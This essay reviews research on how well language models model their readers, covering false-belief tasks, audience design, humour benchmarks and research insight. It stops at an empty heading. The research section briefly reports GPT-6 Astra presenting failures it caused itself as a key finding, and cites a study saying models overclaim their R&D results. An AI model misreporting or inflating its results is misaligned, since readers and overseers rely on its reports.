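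| | Producing true beliefs | Producing false beliefs | Answering questions about the false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

The two Haiku models, both from 2024, did about as well as people at producing true beliefs in a character but almost never produced a false one. The character often only has to stay and watch to form a true belief, while producing a false one requires control over what the character misses.

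Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe. They could usually tell who believed what, but couldn't reliably get someone to hold a particular belief. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It also completed 74 of the 102 false-belief tasks whose questions it had failed, so its wrong answers were a poor guide to whether it could act. Tests made only of questions can therefore underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format.

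GPT-5 did better than people, but the people used a different interface, and their success varied less from one setting to another. The task is also far simpler than writing. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they see, whereas an essayist's readers already hold beliefs formed over years and may not accept what they read. The model was also told which belief to produce, while an essayist has to decide which of a reader's beliefs is worth changing.

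### Choosing a word for a stranger

A Schelling point is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. In the word game that Rocca and colleagues published in July 2026, as in the one with the baker and the chemist, that option depends on what each player knows about the other.

Most of the models did badly, and their written reasoning helps to explain why. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon had to choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The prompt told the tailor that the surgeon didn't know who the tailor was, but the model playing the tailor reasoned that the surgeon did know, and chose "fabric". In another game, neither player knew the other's profession, and the model playing a tailor also chose "fabric". It noted that it had to guess the other player's choice, but picked "fabric" as the material that defines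 tailoring, without considering what the other player knew.

Rocca and colleagues also found many failed games in which a model described both players' knowledge correctly. They take this as evidence that models have trouble turning a correct inference into a good choice. But a game fails if either player chooses badly, so some of those models may have chosen well while their partner chose badly. Asking models to reason explicitly tended to reduce lucky matches, but it increased expected matches only for the most capable models.

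The evidence depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the word lists, played the game best and judged the other models' reasoning. The words it treats as obvious may have given it an advantage.

An essayist faces a similar problem when choosing a comparison. It works only if readers make the same connection as the writer, and they can't ask what the writer meant. If a tailor explains surgery by comparing it to basting a hem, readers who don't sew may miss the connection.

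### How people design speech for an audience

Linguists and psychologists use the term "audience design" for fitting language to listeners. In 1982, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy argued that speakers design what they say for particular listeners, and that listeners count on this when they work out what a speaker means. If a colleague mentions "the meeting", you assume they mean one you can identify, because otherwise they would have told you more. Common ground therefore determines how much a speaker has to spell out.

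The sociolinguist Allan Bell applied the same term to style in 1984. He had noticed that the same newsreaders in New Zealand pronounced words differently on two radio stations, although they read similar news in the same studios. He concluded that they were adjusting to the stations' different audiences. Bell was studying how speakers say something, while Clark and Murphy were mainly concerned with what a speaker has to say for the listener to understand.

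Ellen Isaacs and Clark observed this second kind of adjustment in 1987. They had pairs of people arrange postcards of New York landmarks, with one person describing the cards to the other. Some participants knew the city well and others didn't. Within a few exchanges, the speakers could usually tell whether their partner knew New York. They relied on the landmarks' names with partners who did, and described what the buildings looked like to those who didn't.

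People don't always make these adjustments. William Horton and Boaz Keysar found in 1996 that speakers took account of what a listener could see when they had time, but not when they were in a hurry. The researchers proposed that people first plan an utterance from their own point of view and then correct it for the listener. Writers have more time for that correction, but they can't hear a reader hesitate, as the speakers with the postcards could hear their partner. A model that receives one request and returns one essay is in the same position as a writer.

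### Simpler words or different content

A model can readily change its style when told who the reader is. In a pilot for *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026), four models rewrote stories for children, and the researchers counted how many of the words came from the basic and advanced levels of a standard scale for language learners.

| Model | Basic words | Advanced words | Words per sentence |
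|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.6% | 3.6% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.8% | 6.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.1% | 4.9% | 15.7 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro simplified both vocabulary and sentences. Claude 3.5, an older model, used mostly simple words in sentences of adult length. The pilot gives no figures for the original stories, so it's unclear how much each model changed. It also didn't test whether children understood or liked the texts.

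When a text has the wrong content for its reader, the writer has to change the content, because easier words won't fix it. "Twenty-three people make 253 pairs" is already a simple sentence. Simpler words would help neither Ben, who knows the birthday puzzle, nor Chloe, who doesn't see why pairs matter.

In a second pilot, Cui and colleagues tried to separate the effect of changing the style from the effect of adding details. Ten people rated three versions of passages from eight books: the original, one with the style adapted to a reader's tastes, and one that also drew on the earlier plot to add details suited to that reader. Average satisfaction was 3.43 for the original, 3.51 for the change of style and 4.27 for the version with added details. Ratings for faithfulness to the original fell slightly, from 4.62 to 4.41.

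Their example rewrites *Robinson Crusoe* for a reader who likes stories about trade. In the original, Crusoe searches the wrecked ship and finds a carpenter's chest, which he values above a shipload of gold. The version that changes only the style says much the same in modern English. In the enriched version, Crusoe approaches the wreck like a merchant inspecting an abandoned warehouse, and he risks a "catastrophic loss of equity" when he nearly loses his raft. This fits his past as a plantation owner, though some readers would take it for a parody.

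The pilot had only ten raters, too few to measure precisely how much the added content helped. The model that wrote the enriched version also had more information about the book, which alone might have improved its writing. And the profiles describe what readers enjoy but not what they know, so a writer could include plenty about commerce for the trade enthusiast and still explain things that reader already knows.

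Cui and colleagues then trained a small, 9-billion-parameter model to write for such profiles. They based the profiles on reviews by 780 users of the book site Goodreads, and used a preference model to reward each rewrite according to how well it suited the profile. On a separate automated measure of fit, the small model scored 7.59 before this reinforcement learning and 7.78 after it. GPT-5.2, working from the same profiles, scored 7.59. The gain is small, but it suggests that models can learn to make better use of a description they already have.

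The evidence on whether models adapt their writing for experts and novices is older. Riemer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models failed to adapt educational material to readers' age or schooling, and a 2024 study in which they gave beginners poor coding help. Both studies predate the models that simplified stories most successfully for Cui and colleagues, so they are a poor guide to whether a current model would leave out steps an expert doesn't need.

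### When nobody names the reader

Many requests for text don't mention a reader. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (October 2026) studied how a model words text in that case. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles in its own words without adding or omitting anything of substance. The model refused four, leaving 496 pairs of originals and rewrites. The instructions fixed the content, so the comparison is almost entirely about style.

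| Average | Human article | Model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites were slightly shorter, but they used longer, less common words and a considerably more varied vocabulary. However, the words were easier for a small language model to predict from the ones before them, which normally makes reading faster. Predicted reading time rose slightly per word but fell slightly overall. The more a rewrite shortened an article, the more its predicted time per word tended to rise.

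A neural network estimated the reading times for these articles, and nobody timed actual readers. Cekini and colleagues had trained the network on records of people's eye movements, mostly while they read newspaper articles and an Agatha Christie novel. On new texts, its estimates were off by an average of 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, while the human and machine versions differed by only 3.5. Averaging over 496 pairs removes much of the random error, but it wouldn't remove a consistent error, such as overestimating how much long words slow people down. The training data also covered only people reading human prose, so the estimates may be wrong for text written by a model.

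The changes in vocabulary don't depend on the predictor, and they are the opposite of those in the children's stories. When no reader was specified, GPT-5.6 Terra used longer and rarer words than the journalists had. The studies used different models and texts, but together they suggest that models can write more simply than they do by default, and that naming a reader can change their style.

When a request doesn't specify a reader, the model doesn't know the reader's reading level, what they have already learned, what they wrongly assume or why they are reading. It can infer some of this from the genre. A news article is for people who follow the news, and the journalist's version shows how much explanation one professional thought they needed. But neither the genre nor the journalist's version would show whether a particular reader already knows the story.

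A chatbot could ask who the text is for, but Cekini and colleagues prevented this by telling the model to return only the article. None of these studies measured how often models ask when they are free to. Asking also helps only if the model uses the answers to choose later questions and write the text. The model described earlier, which learned to ask users about their preferences, asked eight very different people the same three questions.

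The person who asks for a text may not be its reader. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a handout on volcanoes. The chatbot might correctly infer from her message that she has a degree in geology, as TalkTuner's chatbot inferred its users' education. But a handout written to suit her would be too hard for her ten-year-old pupils.

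## How funny are language models?

Someone can explain why a joke is funny and still be unable to tell which of two jokes a crowd will prefer, let alone write one, so it helps to consider four abilities separately: recognising that a text is a joke, explaining it, ranking jokes by how funny people find them, and writing new ones. A model's scores can differ widely between these abilities. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a humour expert approved more than 85% of the explanations that OpenAI's o1-preview gave for cartoon captions. But o1, the full version of that model, identified which of two captions people preferred only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

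### Recognising and explaining jokes

Programs could recognise some kinds of joke long before chatbots existed, but Loakman and colleagues warn that they can do this by picking up on incidental features of the text. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, a Japanese study by Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), offers a way to see what current models are responding to. It uses Oogiri, a comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a punchline. One prompt is "a taxi driver who has awakened", and in one answer the driver offers to make the traffic jam "disappear".

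People and three models rated the same answers for funniness from 0 to 4. Deliberately serious answers got low ratings from both, averaging 0.98 from people and 1.33 to 1.40 from the models. Popular answers written for a different prompt averaged only 0.68 from people, but 2.18 to 3.29 from the models. The models evidently recognised that these answers were worded like jokes, but gave too little weight to whether they fitted the prompt. ChatGPT had a similar weakness in 2023, when Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting found that it could explain real jokes but also invented explanations for lines that weren't jokes.

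Explaining a joke often depends on knowing the right fact. Loakman and colleagues had eight models explain 600 jokes, and counted an explanation as good only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and completeness. The models did best on puns that use two meanings of one word, worse on puns that use two words with the same sound, and worst on topical jokes. In one topical joke, the makers of Tide, a laundry detergent, can afford to advertise at the Super Bowl because of a new "teenage snack food market". To get it, a reader has to know that in 2018 teenagers were daring each other to eat laundry pods. GPT-4o and the larger Gemini and Llama models made the connection, but their smaller versions didn't. GPT-4o Mini's explanation was that sales had risen because teenagers are messy eaters.

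Most of those models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Training in reasoning seems to help. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) found that even models whose reasoning training covered only science and mathematics were good at explaining *New Yorker* captions, though letting models reason for longer didn't consistently improve their explanations.

A good explanation of a joke shows that a language model has learned the fact behind it, but is only weak evidence that the model can tell which readers know that fact.

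### Ranking captions and one-liners

Every week, *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions. Visitors to a website then rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. Zhou and colleagues used these ratings to pair captions for the same cartoon. In the easier pairs, one caption was in the crowd's top ten and the other ranked about 1,000th. In the harder pairs, the captions ranked about 30th and 300th. The percentages below show how often each judge picked the caption the crowd preferred.

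| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 51.8 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 53.9 |
| o1 | 69.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o, trained on the crowd's preferences | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Five human experts, average | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Best human expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |

The trained version of GPT-4o learned from 5,580 pairs of captions for 279 cartoons and was tested on 100 others. It slightly outscored the average expert and came close to the best, Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created the contest.

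The trained model predicts the crowd's preferences about as well as experts do, but it may not rank captions as they do. The researchers asked the experts which caption was funnier, not which one the crowd had preferred, so some of their "mistakes" may have been differences of taste. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), an expert captionist got a perfect score on rankings that involved the contest's finalists, chosen by the magazine's editors, but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of the easier pairs and 40% of the harder ones. Predicting the crowd's preferences is a different skill from sharing an editor's judgement. The experts also judged only 100 pairs, so a few different answers could have changed their order.

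Models can also succeed at caption tests for reasons unrelated to humour. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate the editors' choices from other entries. It scored 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but it was responding mostly to formatting, and its corrected score was 0.730. The editors' choices and the other captions came from two different sources, which would explain the differences in formatting. Zhou and colleagues took all their captions from the crowd's rankings, so their test is less likely to have this flaw.

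Newer models can judge short jokes well without special training. In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir (2026) assembled 80 two-sentence texts. In one, a clothing brand has started selling pyjamas that look like office clothes, so anyone who loses their job can go back to bed in the same outfit. Seven professional writers with more than 120 years of combined television experience predicted how funny typical American adults would find each text, from 0 to 3. GPT-5.1's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the median rating of three of these writers, compared with 0.52 for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

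The benchmark's task is easier than choosing between good jokes, because about a quarter of the texts are deliberately not jokes and a model can gain a lot by recognising them. The researchers also chose the three writers partly because they used the whole scale evenly, and those three happened to agree with one another more than the rest did. Still, 0.78 is much higher than the correlations of 0.17 to 0.27 between models and people in the Oogiri study. Besides the newer models, the language and the kind of joke may explain the difference. The professional writers were also predicting a typical audience's reaction, while the Oogiri raters gave their own.

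### Choosing the funniest card

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete the sentence on a black card with a phrase from a white card, often with obscene results. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which a single player picks the funniest of ten white cards. They gave the same choices twice to each of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with the cards in a different order each time.

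The models picked the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds, with Claude scoring highest. Guessing would give 10%. A simple rule that ignores the black card and picks whichever white card players chose most often in 84,110 other rounds gave 19%. Those real players' choices gave the rule an advantage, but the models could see the black card as well as the white ones.

A score of 18% may be better than it sounds. Only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often two people would pick the same card. If they would agree about 20% of the time, Claude's score would be close to a person's.

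The models agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds. Some tended to choose cards in certain positions, such as the third or the last, but this can't explain the agreement because the researchers compared choices across different card orders. A shared preference for certain subjects is a more likely explanation. Jokes about the body made up 31% to 40% of the choices by Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, compared with 21% of the players' choices. All five models were less likely than players to pick cards about politics and society (6% to 8%, against 14%) or identity (3% to 5%, against 10%).

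Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models avoid the transgressive jokes that players of this game enjoy. They didn't test this, and it fits only part of the pattern. Training a model to avoid giving offence might lead it to choose fewer jokes about race or disability, but it wouldn't obviously lead it to choose more jokes about bodily fluids.

### Early attempts at writing jokes

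In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times. More than 90% of its answers were among the same 25 jokes. If all 25 were equally common, someone who asked for ten jokes would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one twice.

Two results from the next year seem to conflict. Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz gave ChatGPT and ordinary people the same short comic tasks, and lay raters judged ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as most people's. But in workshops held by Piotr Mirowski and colleagues, professional comedians used language models to write material and found the output bland and generic.

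Both findings can be true because most people aren't especially funny when a researcher asks them to be, and a model can beat them while still falling far short of a professional. The raters also saw each joke on its own, while the comedians worked with the models for long enough to notice that the jokes were alike. A joke that amuses a stranger may be useless to a comedian, who needs material that other performers don't have and that sounds natural in their own voice. Weak competition from amateurs doesn't fully explain the ratings, though, because Gorenz and Schwarz also found that raters liked ChatGPT's satirical headlines about as much as those of *The Onion*, a professional humour site.

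These studies used models that are now several generations old. The studies are useful mainly because they show how much the answer depends on who judges the jokes and what the judges compare them with.

A system built around a language model can be funnier than the model alone. Toplyn and Amir reported in *Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (January 2025) that jokes by a program called Witscript got as much laughter from audiences as a professional writer's. Toplyn, a comedy writer, created Witscript, which uses a language model to carry out joke-writing procedures that a human expert devised. Some of the knowledge of what makes audiences laugh therefore came from the expert, not the model.

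### What people thought of the models' Oogiri answers

The Oogiri study compares models with people in more detail. Sakabe and colleagues chose 200 prompts, half of them with pictures, from two Japanese websites where players vote on each other's answers. For each prompt, they took the players' answers with the most votes, the fewest and an average number, and got one answer each from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Four native Japanese speakers then rated every answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities. One was empathy, meaning how relatable the answer was and how easily the rater could imagine the situation and feelings in it.

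| Answer | Funniness | Empathy | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 2.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 | 2.14 |
| GPT-4.1, serious answer | 0.98 | 2.02 | 1.37 |

All three models scored between the average and the least popular human answers. Of the five other qualities, empathy was most closely linked to funniness in people's ratings, and it was also the quality on which the models were furthest behind the top human answers. The researchers conclude that a lack of empathy is the models' main weakness.

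One prompt asked for a line to say while tearing up a coupon. The popular human answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say things like "See you next time!" A reader works out that the funeral director has handed out a coupon for a return visit and can easily imagine the customer's reaction. GPT-4.1's answer was "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?" The reader has to guess what calories have to do with the coupon. Raters gave the human answer 3.00 for empathy and GPT-4.1's answer 1.25.

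But Gemini almost matched the average human answer on empathy, and GPT-4.1's serious answers scored higher on it than its jokes did, so the scores don't show that the models are bad at understanding people. An ordinary remark is easy to relate to because it describes what anyone might think. The models seem to have difficulty writing something that is both relatable and unexpected.

### A tournament of nine models

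Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, compared models with one another instead of with people. Nine models wrote jokes for the same 700 prompts, and two language models acted as judges, each picking the funnier joke in every possible pairing. (One of the judges, Llama 3.3 70B, was also a contestant, but it ranked its own jokes eighth.) The researchers turned the results into ratings like those of chess players, where

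P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

On the broader of the researchers' two sets of prompts, GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1,315, followed by Kimi K2 with 1,242. HumorGen-7B, a small model that the researchers had trained for comedy, came third with 1,098. Llama 3.3 70B is about ten times as large but had a rating of only 792, so the formula gives HumorGen an 85% chance of winning a pairing between them. HumorGen would beat Qwen 2.5 7B, a general model of about the same size, more than 96% of the time.

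Training for the task can therefore make up for much of a model's disadvantage in size. General ability still seems to matter, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2 beat the specialist. Ajayi and Mitra built both the tournament and the model that did surprisingly well in it, so an independent test would be useful. The tournament included no human jokes, so a high rating doesn't show that people would laugh.

### The models of late 2026

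Nobody appears to have published a controlled measurement of how funny Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 is. Landymore (2026), in *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*, reports a former employee's account that people at the company were adamant they had used Claude to "solve" humor. The account is second-hand and lacks details about who laughed and what they laughed at.

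The best evidence on ranking comes from models available in March 2026, and the best evidence on writing from models released in 2025. Models have improved so quickly at other tasks that these results may understate what the newest ones can do. However, models that reason better don't reliably judge comedy better. On Toplyn and Amir's benchmark, GPT-5-pro agreed slightly less with the professional writers than the cheaper GPT-5.1 did, though the difference could be due to chance.

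### Why funniness is hard to measure

People find different things funny, so a score depends on who gives it. The seven professional writers in Toplyn and Amir's study all agreed on the rating for only 20% of the texts. One writer's average rating was 0.35 out of 3, while another's was 1.74. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.40 for the seven writers, and 0.42 for the three people who checked a sample of 90 pairs of jokes for Ajayi and Mitra.

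Averaging helps. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the reliability of an average over k similar raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4, this gives 0.73 for four raters and 0.82 for seven. So an average from the Oogiri study can be fairly reliable even if individual raters are not, but a single player's choice in Cards Against Humanity is a poor standard for judging a model.

But averaging also hides the differences between raters that matter most to a writer with a particular audience. A joke that half the raters give 4 and the other half give 0 has the same average as one that everybody gives 2. A comedian might build a career on jokes like the first by performing for the half who like them.

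Machine judges are cheap and consistent, but their ratings of humour differ from people's. In the Oogiri study, GPT-4.1 gave the most popular human answers an average of 2.64 for funniness and the least popular 2.46, a far smaller difference than in people's ratings. It rated all three models' answers above every group of human answers, though people rated them below the average human ones. The models' ratings of funniness followed novelty most closely, while people's followed empathy. Training a model to score well with such a judge might therefore make its jokes stranger rather than funnier.

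Ajayi and Mitra found that no model they tried was a reliable judge of humour without careful prompting. In their final procedure, they prompt the judge to identify the comic techniques in each joke as it decides. Prompted this way, Llama agreed with the three human raters about as well as they agreed with one another (alpha of 0.43 against 0.42). The two machine judges agreed more with each other (0.51), as the models did over the cards. So a similar ranking from two machine judges is only limited evidence that people would produce it too.

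Comparisons with human jokes are often unfair because the human jokes have already been selected for being funny. The most popular Oogiri answer had beaten at least nine others, and on one of the websites at least 99, while each model had a single attempt. Suppose that people and a model are equally funny, and that the ratings of their answers follow a bell curve with an average of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If voters always pick the funniest answer, the best of ten human answers will average about 2.5 and the best of 100 about 2.9, while the model's single answer will average 1.9.

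The answers with an average number of votes are a fairer comparison, and Gemini's were only slightly less funny than those. But even those came from people who play the game for fun and may be better at it than most. Published jokes and stand-up routines are much more heavily selected. Researchers can make the opposite mistake by comparing a model's best jokes with everything a group of people wrote.

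### Which failures suggest a missing audience model?

A poor understanding of the reader would explain some of the models' failures. A writer who explains a punchline has misjudged what readers can work out. Models often make the same mistake in stories by stating the themes outright. In Ajayi and Mitra's joke tournament, the judge named conciseness as a strength in 31% of GPT-5's wins. None of the humour studies counted how often models overexplain, though, and the habit could also come from training on the choices of raters who rewarded clarity.

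A joke can fail in a similar way when it relies on a connection that readers don't make. GPT-4.1's line about calories may refer to something that would explain it, but the raters apparently didn't recognise the reference. People make the same mistake when they tap out a song and expect listeners to recognise a tune that only the tapper can hear. Researchers could test whether a model misjudged its readers by asking it beforehand whether readers would understand the reference. If it predicted that they wouldn't and used the reference anyway, it would show the kind of gap between knowing and doing that other tests have found.

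A model with good theory of mind could still repeat jokes, just as a comedian who understands a crowd can tell the same joke every night. ChatGPT's 25 jokes were popular ones, and in a new conversation it had no record of which ones the user had heard. Post-training also reduces the variety of a model's writing, whatever information it has about readers. Repetition within a single conversation is better evidence of poor theory of mind, because the earlier text shows that the reader already knows the joke.

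Excessive caution also doesn't show that a model can't predict what an audience will find funny. It might correctly predict that a late-night crowd would laugh at a joke about religion, but avoid the joke because its developer trained it to. A different policy might change that, but better knowledge of the crowd wouldn't. Some of the comedians who worked with Mirowski and colleagues complained about this kind of restriction.

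Clichés are harder to classify. The judge in the tournament identified a cliché in 51% of Llama 3.3 70B's losing jokes and a weak punchline in 41%. Llama may not have recognised that readers would find the clichéd jokes stale, or it may have been unable to produce better ones. If a model could reliably pick the fresher of two jokes but kept writing stale ones, its weakness would be in producing ideas, not in judging how readers would take them.

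The caption contest offers the most direct evidence that models lack knowledge of an audience. Zhou and colleagues first tried describing a judge to the models, using nine descriptions that included a literature student, a lawyer and Mankoff himself. The best description raised GPT-4o's score on the easier pairs from 73.5% to 76.5%, but with only 200 pairs and nine attempts, chance could easily produce a gain of that size. Telling GPT-4o to judge as Mankoff made no difference.

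Training on the crowd's preferences helped far more. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) applies preference modelling to writing jokes as well. GPT-4o could already explain many of the captions, so the training probably taught it which ones people like. But the ratings used for training and testing came from the same contest, so it is unclear whether the model learned what this crowd enjoys or what makes a caption good for almost anyone.

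## Can models give readers new insight or change their minds?

A reader may need weeks to find out whether an apparent insight holds up, whereas a comedian learns within seconds whether a joke has worked. Giving readers new insight also requires both discovering something and explaining it so that a reader who didn't expect it can see why it is true. A model might do one well and the other badly.

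### A result that was new to everyone

In October 2026, a language model settled a central question in theoretical computer science. The question concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition involves three true-or-false variables (for example, "A is true, or B is false, or C is true"). With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of values. Researchers knew methods faster than checking every combination, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method must still take time that grows like 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero.

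Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with a method that takes time 2^o(n), where the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. An internal version of Claude found the core of the method on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. The proof is also written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether anybody finds it convincing.

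Many specialists had believed the hypothesis, and none of them knew of a proof that it was false. The model could therefore offer every reader something new without knowing what each reader believed. Bayesian surprise measures how far a text moves someone's beliefs. By this measure, a specialist who had thought the hypothesis 95% likely to be true would get about 4.3 bits from the title alone.

But readers can't learn from the title why the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation, but Hexagon, which hosts the paper, still labels it "Human understanding: some parts". A discovery can evidently be correct and important before people fully understand it.

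It is also unusually easy in mathematics to find out what readers would like to know. Specialists had written down the hypothesis, their reasons for believing it and what would follow if it were false. Ana, who misjudged the odds of a shared birthday, had never written down her mistake, so a model would have had to guess that she was making it in order to offer her an insight.

### Choosing what matters

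Researchers usually have to decide which results are worth a reader's attention, because most research doesn't start from a famous open question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on its own everyday work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. In the round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

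In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and could look at many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a chart too crowded to get a point across, whereas Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

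A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings.

An experiment produces many true statements, and the key findings are the ones that would change what readers think or do. To choose them, a model needs some idea of what readers already think. But it can also choose badly because it misunderstands the experiment. GPT-6 Astra hadn't noticed that its own settings had caused the failures, so it could have made the same mistake even if it had known Epoch's readers perfectly.

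The cluttered chart is better evidence of a poor judgement about readers, because Fable 5.1 had trouble deciding what to leave out, rather than drawing the chart. Epoch has dropped basic chart-making from the test because the model usually does it acceptably at the first attempt.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar contrast when they compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is a demanding standard, since most political scientists wouldn't meet it either. The models' weakness at picking questions may not last, as Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's research taste has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert's.

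Scientists who review papers for a conference also judge what matters to readers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews as written by a language model. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers with one human review and one machine-written one, and used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned.

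The machine-written reviews put less weight on whether a paper was clear and significant, and more on whether others could reproduce it or use it at a larger scale. Their scores were also a full point higher on average. Reviewers who broke the rules by having a model write their reviews may not have told it what to look for, so the reviews may show what models emphasise by default. A reviewer can check much of a paper's reproducibility from its text but needs to know what the field already believes to judge its significance.

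### Ideas that looked better on paper

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested models' research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 experts in language processing to write one idea each, and used a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce ideas on the same topics. Another language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that reviewers couldn't tell them apart by their prose. Seventy-nine experts then reviewed the ideas.

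The reviewers rated novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, giving the experts' ideas an average of 4.84 and the model's ideas 5.64. When one of the researchers chose among the model's ideas by hand, the average rose to 5.81. The reviewers also found the model's ideas more exciting.

The experts may not have been at their best, since most of them thought of their idea during the study instead of submitting one they already had. The model also repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 or so rough ideas it generated for each topic were distinct. A reviewer who saw just one of them could still find it original, as someone who asks a chatbot for a single joke may not realise that it tells everyone the same ones.

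For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. The researchers didn't choose their ideas and didn't know whether a person or a model had written them. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures, although 43 projects are too few to establish that reversal.

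Reviewers who read only a proposal have to guess how the experiments will turn out. An idea can look insightful to them because it goes against expectations in a plausible way, but only the experiments show whether those expectations were wrong. Reviewers in the first study were therefore judging something close to surprise, while those in the second could also judge whether the surprise was justified.

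The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since testing an idea doesn't make it less original. Perhaps the finished papers made it easier to see how much an idea resembled earlier work, or disappointing results lowered every score. In either case, the first impression was too generous. Readers of an essay usually have only a first impression, because they don't spend 100 hours testing its ideas.

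The model in these studies dates from 2024. In a more recent test, models tried to find a new training method that worked as well as one people had published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, that the best attempt achieved only 15% of the published method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These results are early and use only one method for comparison. Owen and Bye answered the title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". When a model exaggerates its results, readers who can't check them will see more insight than there is.

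Polished prose can also improve a first impression. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve passages from 2022 papers on language processing, using prompts such as "Please polish the following text". In a pilot study, 20 experts rated the improved versions as more understandable and more exciting, though many also expressed negative attitudes towards language models. GPT-3.5 was asked to improve the writing, so any extra excitement came mostly from the wording. Si and colleagues removed this advantage from their comparison by using a common style, but ordinary readers see the ideas and the polish together.

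### Talking to believers in conspiracy theories

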